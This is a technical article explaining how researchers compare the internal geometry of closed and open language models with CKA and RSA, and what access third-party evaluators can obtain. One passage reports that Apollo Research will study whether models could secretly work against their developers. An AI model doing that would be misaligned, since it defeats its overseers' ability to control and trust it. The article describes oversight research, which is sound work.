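# Comparing the internal representations of closed and open language models with similarity analysis

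## Representations, closed models and comparison over shared inputs

Similarity analysis is a family of methods for finding out whether two neural networks arrange the same inputs in the same way. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and some inputs get nearly the same list while others get very different ones. Researchers give both networks the same fixed set of inputs, work out which inputs have similar lists in each network, and compare the two patterns. Neuroscientists developed the approach to compare brains with one another and with computer models. Machine-learning researchers now use it on large language models, the networks that produce the text in chat assistants. The comparison is harder when one of the models is closed, meaning that its developer keeps the weights (the numbers set during training) private and outsiders can use the model only through a service.

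### What a model computes for an input

A language model begins by splitting a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a starting vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector at every token position. Its attention part brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward part reworks each position by itself. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write the running total, which the field calls the residual stream, as

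$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, and $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$ add to it.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input. Its number of entries is the model's width, $d$. People often call a single entry a neuron.

A sentence of nine tokens has nine activations at every layer, but comparing models usually requires one vector per sentence. Some researchers use the last token's activation. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, average the activations of all the ordinary tokens at the second-to-last layer. Researchers apply the same rule to every input in the stimulus set, the fixed list of $n$ inputs that both models receive. They then stack the resulting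 vectors into the representation matrix, an $n$ by $d$ table with one row per input and one column per vector entry. For 1,000 sentences and a model of width 4,096, the matrix holds about four million numbers.

### Why neurons do not pair up

Column 17 in one such table need not behave like column 17 in another, and the tables often have different numbers of columns. Neuroscientists had the same problem comparing animals. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that a "neuron-to-neuron functional correspondency cannot exist" because individuals have different numbers of neurons. Even when two models have the same number of columns, training starts from random weights, so nothing ties a column in one to the column with the same number in the other.

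Two activation spaces can differ by a rotation as well as by the order of their columns. A rotation can change every number in a space while preserving the information, so reordering the columns until they match isn't enough.

Take a toy model of width two in which the sentence "The cat slept" has the activation (2, 1), and suppose the next layer computes the first entry minus the second, which is 1. Its weights are then (1, −1). Now give the plane a quarter-turn anticlockwise. The activation becomes (−1, 2) and the weights, turned the same way, become (1, 1). The layer computes −1 + 2, which is again 1. In general, if $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) then $QQ^{\top} = I$, and *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the cancellation in one line:

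$$(hQ)(Q^{\top}W) = hW$$

Rotate the activations, rotate the next weight matrix to match, and everything downstream is as it was.

Real transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, also have a normalization step between the residual stream and the weights. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by a quantity proportional to its length, which rotation does not change. *ARO* (2026) states that for the outputs to stay unchanged, the same rotation has to apply to the embeddings (the table of starting vectors), every layer and the final output matrix. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) contains a proof that a copy rotated in this way gives the same outputs as the original for every input sequence, although the numbers in its columns differ. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models on four-bit numbers, makes use of this by rotating the model first.

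*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, and that this rotation can be learned from a single batch of activations. The experiments range from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, an open model with 70 million parameters, so the evidence is limited to small models that share an architecture. A rotation alone cannot account for the relationship between two models of different widths.

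Individual columns can also have some meaning. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates stand out in practice, although the mathematics of the architecture makes every coordinate arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. But standing out in one model does not give a column a counterpart in another.

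### Comparing relations between inputs

We can avoid this problem by measuring how every input relates to every other input inside each model, then comparing the two sets of relations instead of the coordinates. The example below uses three short sentences as inputs, with invented activations. Model A has width two and Model B has width three. The third column shows Model A after the quarter-turn.

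| Sentence | Model A | Model A, rotated | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept. | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 2, 1) |
| The dog slept. | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2, 0) |
| Interest rates rose. | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) | (−1, −2, −2) |

Column by column, these have little in common. Now take the inner product of each pair of rows: multiply the entries that share a position and add up the results. For the cat and dog sentences, model A gives 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and model B gives 0×(−1) + 2×2 + 1×0 = 4. All the inner products together form the Gram matrix, which has $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the width of the model:

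| Gram matrix | Cat | Dog | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 4 | −6 |
| Dog | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Rates | −6 | −3 | 9 |

Distances work just as well. The straight-line distance between the cat and dog sentences in model A is $\sqrt{(2-1)^2 + (1-2)^2}$, or about 1.41. The table of all such distances is the dissimilarity matrix:

| Dissimilarity matrix | Cat | Dog | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1.41 | 5.10 |
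| Dog | 1.41 | 0 | 4.47 |
| Rates | 5.10 | 4.47 | 0 |

The activations from model A, its rotated copy and the wider model B all give exactly these two tables. The two animal sentences are close together, and the one about interest rates is far from both.

The squared distance between two activations is the sum of their diagonal entries in the Gram matrix minus twice the entry for the pair. For cat and rates, it is 5 + 9 − 2(−6) = 26, so the distance is about 5.10. Shifting every activation by the same amount changes the inner products but not the distances, so centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares two Gram matrices, first subtracts the average activation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two dissimilarity matrices instead.

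Uneven stretching changes the relative distances between activations. Multiplying the second entry of every activation in model A by ten puts the cat sentence about as far from the dog sentence (10.05) as from the one about interest rates (11.18). No information is lost, since dividing by ten restores the original values. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a good measure should ignore rotation and overall scale but register uneven stretching. They base this on experiments in which networks that started from different random weights developed similar directions of greatest variation, and therefore similar distances between examples. A measure that ignored stretching would miss this similarity.

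The distance measure can also depend on the coordinates. Many studies use one minus the correlation between two activations. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit explains that this distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 1 for no correlation and 2 for perfect anticorrelation. Correlation subtracts each vector's average across its entries, and that average depends on the coordinates. In the toy example, the distance between the cat and dog sentences is 2, the maximum, in model A but 0 in its rotated copy. The problem mostly disappears when the vectors have thousands of entries that average close to zero, because the correlation then nearly equals the cosine of the angle between them, which rotation doesn't change.

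### Where the idea came from

Psychologists proposed this idea before there were activations to apply it to. Shepard and Chipman argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of something unrelated, but need not itself be square. This approach is called second-order comparison because it compares two sets of relations.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, applied this to artificial networks to settle a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that the meaning of a concept is its position in a network's space of activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody could tell whether two such spaces were the same without first knowing that their dimensions meant the same thing. Laakso and Cottrell answered that two spaces are the same if their points keep the same distances from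 one another, even if the dimensions differ in meaning or number. They proposed correlating the distances between points in one space with the corresponding distances in the other.

To test this, they trained small networks to sort light readings from colour samples into five colour names, using four encodings of the readings and five networks for each encoding. Distances in the hidden layer correlated above 0.87 between networks that shared an encoding, and above 0.8 between networks trained on three of the different encodings. The second figure is less impressive because those three encodings were already correlated with one another before any training. The fourth encoding was almost unrelated to the others, and the hidden-layer distances of networks trained on it correlated somewhat less with the rest. All the networks had also learned the same five labels, which by itself pushes the representations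 of reds together and away from those of blues. In a further experiment they varied the number of hidden units, and the representations were again similar.

Neuroscientists turned the idea into a general method. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, proposed the dissimilarity matrix as a common basis for relating brain measurements to computer models, other kinds of measurement and other species when no one can say which unit corresponds to which. A month later, Kriegeskorte and colleagues published a comparison of monkey and human responses to the same 92 photographs of objects, in a part of the brain that handles object recognition. The monkey data were firing rates of 674 single cells in two animals. The human data came from brain scans of four people and covered 316 voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold a great many cells. Cells can't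 be sensibly paired with voxels, but the two dissimilarity matrices matched well. In both, animate objects were separate from inanimate ones, and faces formed a tight cluster. About two-thirds of the individual images had significantly consistent positions in the two species.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, later called this method the "representational dissimilarity trick". It requires that both systems receive the same stimuli. Row 12, for example, must correspond to the same photograph or sentence in both tables, because the inputs are the only thing the two systems share.

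Kornblith and colleagues brought the approach into mainstream machine learning in 2019 and showed that CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks with different random initializations and widths. By October 2026, Wu and Khosla were applying RSA to 16 open language models, from older text encoders to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

### Open models, closed models and the reasons for comparing

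An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Whoever runs it can record every activation at every layer, so building its representation matrix is routine. With a closed model, such as those in the GPT and Gemini families, an outsider can only send text to a service and receive text back, along with, at best, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. The activations stay on the developer's machines, so the outsider can't build a representation matrix from them.

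Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, mostly requires full access to a model's internals. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, describe a field split between large laboratories that study their own models in private and academic groups that study small open models and hope the findings generalize. They say most people, however, use closed models. This is their characterization and not a survey of the field, but outsiders seem to have little alternative to studying open models. An open model that researchers study in place of a closed one is a surrogate, and they need to check whether it is a suitable substitute.

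Second-order comparison suits closed models better than most methods because it never uses the model's coordinates. It needs only a table of relations among $n$ inputs, which for 1,000 sentences means 499,500 pairs, so any form of access that yields those relations is enough. A developer could in principle publish a Gram matrix without releasing the weights. This would still reveal a lot, since a Gram matrix determines the activations for those inputs up to a rotation.

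People make such comparisons for different purposes, and a result that is useful for one may not be for another. The most modest aim is to learn whether two models have a similar geometry over a given set of stimuli. Even that question may not have a single answer. Wu and Khosla find strong agreement about the broad layout of sentences but much weaker agreement about which sentences are close neighbours.

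A safety researcher or an auditor usually also wants to know whether an open model is a fair surrogate, so that findings about its internals also hold for the closed model. Similar geometry is at most partial evidence for this. Chlenski and colleagues found that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the prompt produced it.

Other researchers ask whether all models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, a claim known as the Platonic representation hypothesis. Comparing a single pair of models cannot settle this, and the direct evidence comes mainly from models whose internals researchers can inspect. If the hypothesis is true, it gives some reason to expect a closed model to resemble the open ones, even where nobody outside the company can measure the resemblance.

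## What a closed model lets an outsider measure

How much an outsider can measure depends on what the developer releases. Two options provide more than text or a few probabilities but less than access to the activations. The developer can compute a table of relations among the inputs and release only that table, or the outsider can buy vectors from a commercial embedding service.

### Activations

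An analyst working inside the company, or through a research interface that exposes the model's internals, can build the full representation matrix for any layer and any stimulus set. They can then use any similarity measure, including those that try to match individual neurons. If a result looks odd, they can try another layer or new inputs. The results can directly support the claim that this version of the closed model has much the same geometry as the open one on the tested inputs and at the tested layer. An analyst who can also change activations while the model runs can test whether the same change has the same effect in both models, which similarity analysis alone can't show.

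Structured access means letting outsiders do specified things with a model through a controlled channel, without giving them the weights. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts what researchers might need into five categories: sampling outputs, fine-tuning (further training), inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information such as the training data. It lists the residual stream separately from neuron values and attention patterns, so an agreement that grants access to "activations" should specify which vectors it covers.

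Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models built by the researchers' own organisations, nine used open models and two used a mixture. None relied solely on an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model. The papers date from 2020 to early 2023, but ordinary APIs still don't return the model internals that interpretability research needs.

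The research API that Bucknall and Trager recommend wouldn't return activations either. It would offer the raw scores behind a model's output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, fuller information about each model, and continued access to older versions. Stable versions matter for similarity analysis because the same model has to produce every row of the table. Bucknall and Trager leave out reading and modifying internals because such access is sensitive and the methods that use it were immature. They also warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the weights.

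### A matrix in place of the activations

Bucknall and Trager's taxonomy includes a kind of access that comes close to what a similarity analyst needs, in which researchers could run a computation on a model's internals without seeing the values themselves. Their example is training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Computing a Gram matrix would also fit. The developer would run the stimulus set through the model, multiply the representation matrix by its transpose, and return the $n$ by $n$ result.

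That table is enough for CKA. The centering step subtracts the average activation from every row of the representation matrix, but the analyst can get the same result from the Gram matrix $K$ alone:

$$\tilde K_{ij} = K_{ij} - \bar K_{i\cdot} - \bar K_{\cdot j} + \bar K$$

Here $\bar K_{i\cdot}$ is the average of row $i$, $\bar K_{\cdot j}$ is the average of column $j$, and $\bar K$ is the average of the whole table. For the three toy sentences about the cat, the dog and interest rates, this gives:

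| Centered Gram matrix | Cat | Dog | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Rates | −6 | −4 | 10 |

Centering the activations first leads to the same numbers. Model A's average activation is (0, 1), so its centered activations are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, −1), and their inner products are the entries above. If $\tilde L$ is the centered Gram matrix of the open model, then the linear form of CKA is

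$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

The closed model's activations don't appear anywhere in it.

RSA uses distances, which the analyst can compute from the Gram matrix, as in the toy example. The analyst can also rank each input's neighbors by distance to compute mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. Centering the table of squared straight-line distances in the same way and multiplying by −½ gives back $\tilde K$, so a developer could release either table.

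Correlation distance is an exception because a Gram matrix doesn't contain each vector's average across its own entries, so the developer would have to compute this distance before releasing anything. A table of correlation distances leaves out the vectors' lengths, so an analyst who has only that table can't calculate CKA for the original activations.

What does the developer give away? Any centered Gram matrix factors as

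$$\tilde K = U\Lambda U^{\top} = YY^{\top}, \qquad Y = U\Lambda^{1/2}$$

where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of $\tilde K$ and $\Lambda$ holds its eigenvalues. Each row of $Y$ is a set of coordinates for one input. Any other centered activations with the same Gram matrix differ from $Y$ only by a rotation or reflection, apart from extra columns of zeros if the widths differ. The recipient therefore has the centered activations in everything but their orientation.

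The recipient can train a linear probe on $Y$ to find out, for instance, whether the model separates true sentences from false ones, but can't tell what any individual neuron did. A developer that releases a Gram matrix for a list of sensitive prompts should expect people to train such probes. The matrix doesn't contain the model's weights, however, or its activations for any input outside the list.

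A large enough table can also reveal the model's width. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and the rank of a centered Gram matrix can't exceed $n - 1$ or $d$. Suppose the width is 4,096. With 1,000 sentences, the rank is at most 999, so the recipient learns only that the width is at least the rank. With 5,000 sentences whose activations span all 4,096 dimensions, the rank is 4,096 and the other 904 eigenvalues are zero apart from rounding error, so counting the nonzero eigenvalues gives the width. If the activations span fewer dimensions, the count is only a lower bound, and rounded or noisy entries can make it hard to tell which eigenvalues are zero.

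Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether arrangements of this kind could keep a model's details private. One thought researchers could map some of a model's structure without seeing the actual numbers, while another thought any such arrangement would reveal a lot about the architecture, including the sizes of its components. For Gram matrices, both seem to be right, depending on the number of stimuli, $n$. A cautious developer could keep $n$ smaller than the model's width, or take the open model's matrix from the analyst and return only the CKA score.

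The analyst also has to trust the developer. It is easy to check that a matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, as a genuine Gram matrix must be, but the analyst cannot prove from the matrix alone which model or layer it came from. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal by OpenMined in which auditors would write their code using mock versions of a system and its data, then have it run remotely on the real system. This would specify the computation in advance, but someone would still have to confirm that the real system was the one in public use. Once that is confirmed, a released matrix supports the same claim about geometry as direct access does, but only for the layer and inputs that the developer ran.

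### Vectors from an embedding service

Several companies sell access to embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and similar tasks. The vectors for a set of texts form a representation matrix with a known number of columns, so an analyst can compute CKA, RSA and nearest-neighbor overlap in the usual way.

It is hard to know what the vectors represent. The analyst sees only the model's final output, not its intermediate layers, and the provider may have shortened or rescaled that output. The provider also need not say whether the embedding model shares any weights with its chat model. Outsiders have had similar trouble with chat models. Bucknall and Trager cite researchers who gave up on comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, two OpenAI model families, because they couldn't tell whether the base models were the same. A high similarity score therefore shows that the embedding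 model resembles the open model, but applying that finding to the provider's chat model would require evidence of how the embedding and chat models are related.

### Log-probabilities of a few tokens

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, the analyst can subtract one log-probability from the other to get the log-odds. This number has a simple relationship to the activations. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final, normalized activation $z$ with a vector $u$ belonging to that token. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from all of them, so the constant cancels:

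$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

Chlenski and colleagues build their comparison of open and closed models on this identity. It means the log-odds are a one-dimensional projection of the activation, and such a projection can badly distort the distances between sentences. In the toy example, if the difference between the two token vectors is (1, −1), Model A's three sentences get log-odds of 1, −1 and −3. The dog sentence is then as far from the cat sentence as from the one about interest rates, although in the full space it was about three times closer to the cat sentence.

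When each model gives one number per input, the natural measure of similarity is the correlation between the two models' log-odds. Linear CKA adds no information here because, with a single column per model, it equals the squared correlation. A question with three or four possible answers yields two or three independent numbers per input. If the tokens that the service returns don't include one of the answers, the data for that input are incomplete.

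A high correlation means that the models lean the same way on the same inputs for this question, but it doesn't establish that their activations have the same geometry. Chlenski and colleagues point out that a low correlation rules out a close match under one simple relationship, in which a linear map takes one model's activations to the other's and its yes-or-no direction to the other's. Weaker kinds of similarity remain possible.

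Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives end users any log-probabilities. They could use GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which are not the newest models from either company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples of frontier models. Providers can change what they return from one model to the next, so an analyst has to check each model, and a method that relies on log-probabilities may work only on models that providers are about to retire.

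### Text alone

Every chat service returns text, so the analyst can count how often two models give the same answer, or ask the same question repeatedly and estimate the probability of an answer from the replies. With a hundred replies, the estimate is accurate to within about 0.1, which is coarse compared with a log-probability.

An outsider can also ask a model how similar two sentences are and put the ratings in a dissimilarity matrix. RSA can be run on this matrix, but the result describes the model's stated judgements. A model can rate two sentences as similar even if their activations are far apart. Filling the matrix is also laborious because it takes one question for every pair of sentences. Text alone supports the claim that two models behave alike on the inputs tested, but any conclusion about their internals is a guess.

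| Access | What the analyst gets | Measures available | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | An $n$ by $d$ matrix for any layer and any inputs | All of them | The two models have a similar geometry on these inputs at these layers |
| Matrix from the developer | An $n$ by $n$ table for one layer and a fixed list of inputs | CKA, RSA with straight-line distance, nearest-neighbor overlap | Similar geometry at that layer, provided the developer computed the table as described |
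| Embedding service | One output vector per text | CKA, RSA, nearest-neighbor overlap | The embedding model has a similar geometry to the open model |
| Log-probabilities | One or a few log-odds per input | Correlation of log-odds | The models lean the same way on this question |
| Text | Answers or stated ratings | Agreement rates, RSA on the ratings | The models behave alike on these inputs |

### What third parties can obtain in late 2026

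Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google and after consulting 39 experts. It defines three levels of access. Black-box evaluators see final outputs, grey-box evaluators also get raw scores and "selected activations", and white-box evaluators get everything, including the weights. A Gram matrix would probably count as grey-box access. The framework is a non-binding proposal. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further, because companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that the code doesn't define appropriate access.

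In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that each frontier company give embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, the evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and training pipelines. That description doesn't mention activations. Employee-like access could include them, depending on which employees the company has in mind.

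CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have Anthropic hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. It lists model architecture among the things that remain off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, instead says that Anthropic can ask METR to remove architecture details from its publications. The difference would matter for similarity analysis because a model's width is part of its architecture. If CNA is right, METR might not be allowed to see a Gram matrix large enough to reveal the width. If UA.News is right, METR could compute the matrix but might have to publish only the similarity score.

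At least one outside group is due to work with the internals of a closed frontier model. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November, and one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyze model internals. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and training data. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, Goodfire's access covers internal signals during training. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire says it will have, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

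The other three agreements, as described, focus on behavior and records. METR will sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read the run's training and monitoring records. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints. These queries return outputs, but not necessarily activations. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo to protect its own intellectual property.

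None of these assignments is a comparison with an open model. No published outside study seems to have applied CKA or RSA to the activations of a current closed frontier model, though developers may have made such comparisons privately. Chlenski and colleagues compared closed GPT and Gemini models with open ones, but only through log-probabilities, and they had to leave the closed models out of every measure that required internals. A developer could compare its model with an open one using little computing, since it would only need to run a few thousand sentences through its model once and multiply two matrices.

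## Choosing inputs that both models can be tested on

A developer that agrees to run inputs through its closed model needs a list of the inputs and exact instructions for processing them. Each row must represent the same input in both models' matrices, and a mismatch can't be detected from the score alone. On the three toy sentences, models A and B have identical Gram matrices, so their CKA is 1. Swapping the dog and interest-rate rows in only model B's table lowers CKA to 0.17, although neither model has changed.

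Keeping the rows in order is easy, but making sure that both models read the same text and that each row holds the same kind of vector is harder.

### Giving both models the same text

If two models are each given the first 512 tokens of a long document, the one whose tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces reads a shorter passage. Cutting the document at a fixed number of characters or bytes avoids this. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) aligns documents under the Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 tokenizers by recording the byte at which each token begins. At context lengths of 4,096 bytes and above, the passages were within 36 bytes of the intended length.

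Chat models usually receive more than the user's words. Software wraps each message in a chat template, which adds markers at the start and end of the turn and sometimes default instructions. Templates differ between model families. The provider may also add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the message and hidden from the user. In most current language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so any text before a sentence can change the activations throughout it.

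Centering removes any part of the change that is the same for every sentence. But an instruction to refuse questions about weapons would probably shift the representation of a sentence about rifles more than that of a sentence about cats, and centering can't remove that difference.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) found in *From Associations to Activations* that context alone can change a similarity score between models by more than 0.2. They extracted activations for 5,000 nouns from eight open chat models and correlated each model's table of similarities between nouns with the average table of the other seven. The mean correlation was 0.57 when they averaged each noun's activation over 50 ordinary web sentences, and 0.79 to 0.80 when the noun appeared in a single fixed prompt, such as a question about its meaning. All eight models received the same text in each condition, so these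 results don't measure the effect of a hidden prompt that only one model has.

The simplest way to match the inputs is to give both models the sentence with no chat template or system prompt. A developer can do this with its own model, but users of a chat service normally can't. Because nobody uses a chat assistant this way, a claim about the deployed assistant requires a second run in each model's own chat format, with an empty system prompt.

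When an analyst collects vectors or probabilities through a public service, the provider may replace the model without changing its name. If that happens after input 600, the distances between the first 600 rows and the later rows compare outputs from two different models. Requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one, reduces the risk. The analyst can also resend the first few inputs at the end and check whether the results differ more than they do between two immediate repeats.

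### Taking one vector from each sentence

Suppose a stimulus is "The cat unfastened its collar." Two tokenizers might split it like this (the splits are invented):

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| First | The / cat / unfastened / its / collar / . | 6 |
| Second | The / cat / un / fast / ened / its / collar / . | 8 |

The two models have different numbers of activations for the same sentence, so the analyst needs a rule that turns each set into one row.

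One rule is to take the last token, which is the full stop in both cases. It is the only token that can draw on the whole sentence, and the analyst can find it without knowing how the tokenizer split the rest. The rule fails if one tokenizer merges the full stop with a closing quotation mark, so every stimulus should end with a full stop and nothing after it. It also fails inside a chat template if "last" means the last token of the whole prompt, which is usually the marker that opens the model's reply. The activation there may reflect the coming answer more than the sentence.

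Averaging over all the tokens weights the same word differently under different tokenizers. "Unfastened" makes up one-sixth of the average under the first tokenizer and three-eighths under the second. In a model that processes text left to right, the average also includes early tokens, whose activations reflect little of the sentence. An opening "The" has exactly the same activation in every sentence that starts with it, provided no other text comes first.

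In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and used CKA to compare its activations with those of a vision model that saw the images. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did about as well as using the best single tokens near the end. Averaging over 128 tokens that the model then generated raised CKA from 0.184 to 0.410. This gain is hard to use when comparing two language models, because each would write a different continuation and the rows would no longer come from the same text. The analyst could give both models the same prewritten continuation, but it isn't clear that this would preserve the gain.

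Average activations also depend on text length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, describe each token's activation as a direction $\mu$ that all tokens share plus random variation. Averaging over $m$ tokens keeps $\mu$ and divides the typical size of the variation by $\sqrt{m}$, so longer texts look more alike regardless of content. They tested this on 164 programming problems with solutions in four languages. The other languages had seemed closer to Python than to one another. In four code models, the ratio of token counts explained 52 to 75 percent of the variation in that closeness.

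Mitra and Kumar compared texts within one model, but the same effect can inflate the measured similarity between models. A sentence that is long for one tokenizer is usually long for another, so both models' tables reflect the same pattern of lengths. Subtracting the average activation removes $\mu$, but under their description a 5-token sentence still lies about twice as far from the average as a 20-token one, so it counts for more in CKA. Using stimuli of similar length largely avoids the problem.

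If the comparison is about words, the analyst can average each model's activations over a single word's span. "Unfastened" occupies characters 9 to 18 of the example sentence. The first model produces one activation for those characters, and the second produces three, which the analyst averages. Schiekiera and colleagues average over every token whose characters overlap the word. This method requires a record of where each token begins and ends, which outsiders often can't get for a closed model. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level reasoning, had to exclude models with closed tokenizers from its tokenizer analysis for this reason. In a private run, the developer can apply the character spans itself.

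The different splits may matter less in later layers. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models fed one character at a time rebuild representations of many, but not all, whole words in their hidden layers. However, *TokDrift* (2025) rewrites code to change how the tokenizer splits it, and under two of its spacing rules, the activations for the original and rewritten code still differed considerably in the middle layers.

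Choosing which layers to compare also requires a rule, since layer 20 is halfway through a 40-layer model but more than two-thirds of the way through a 28-layer one. When Wu and Khosla look beyond the second-to-last layer, they compare models at the same fraction of their depth. Agreement under RSA generally declined with depth, so scores from different layers aren't interchangeable.

Another option is to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and summarize the results. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) does this with last-token activations from 23 open models. Averaging over all layer pairs gives phi-4 a CKA of only 0.92 with itself, because its early layers differ from its late ones. Pairing each layer with its best match gives 1. For the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of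 Gemma 3, the average is 0.106 and the best-match score is 0.288. Anyone reporting a single CKA figure therefore has to state which layers went into it.

### What the stimulus set tests

A similarity score describes how two models arrange the chosen inputs, so it can change when the inputs change. Potter and colleagues computed CKA on Wikipedia text, two sets of math problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions. Agreement on which models were alike was relatively poor between Wikipedia text and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

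Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, studied this more systematically with 64 vision models and 23 image datasets. They computed CKA for every pair of models on each dataset, then checked whether pairs that scored high on one dataset also scored high on another. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity were fairly stable, while those in the middle varied most. It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, but a middling score from one stimulus set is weak evidence about any other set.

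Wu and Khosla vary the sentences deliberately, using five classes of stimuli with 150 groups each. A group has one anchor sentence and 50 neighbors that share a particular property with it. One language model wrote the sentences and another audited them. The process discarded at least 29,780 sentences, more than half of them from the class in which neighbors share a syntactic form. Half of Wu and Khosla's 16 open models are text encoders, and none has more than about 7 billion parameters.

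For each pair of models, they ran RSA on the 50 neighbors in each group and averaged the results over the 150 groups. They also ran it across the 150 anchors of each class, which share no particular property, and averaged the results over the five classes.

| What the sentences share | What varies | Mean RSA |
|---|---|---|
| The task or correct response | Phrasing | 0.52 |
| Meaning | Word choice and syntax | 0.50 |
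| No particular property (the anchors) | Everything | 0.48 |
| Discourse context | The sentence within that context | 0.46 |
| Relations between entities | Which entities take part | 0.44 |
| Syntactic form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |

The models agreed about how 50 paraphrases of one sentence relate to each other at least as well as they agreed about the anchors, even though topics as different as cooking and finance might seem easier to agree on. The gaps of a few hundredths are too small to support conclusions, particularly because the baseline of 0.48 averages five different sets of anchors. The drop to 0.33 for the class with shared syntax is more robust, since that class scored lowest at every depth and under two other measures. Differences in sentence form, perhaps including length, may account for much of the agreement on ordinary text, and holding the form fixed removes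 those differences.

RSA on unaltered sentences doesn't reveal which features of the sentences the agreement depends on. Wu and Khosla address this with counterfactual RSA, which alters the inputs of one model and leaves the other's alone. Let $g(x_j)$ be an altered version of sentence $x_j$, and let $f_B$ give model B's activation. Model A's distances stay as they were, while model B's become

$$D^{B,g}_{ij} = d\big(f_B(x_i),\, f_B(g(x_j))\big)$$

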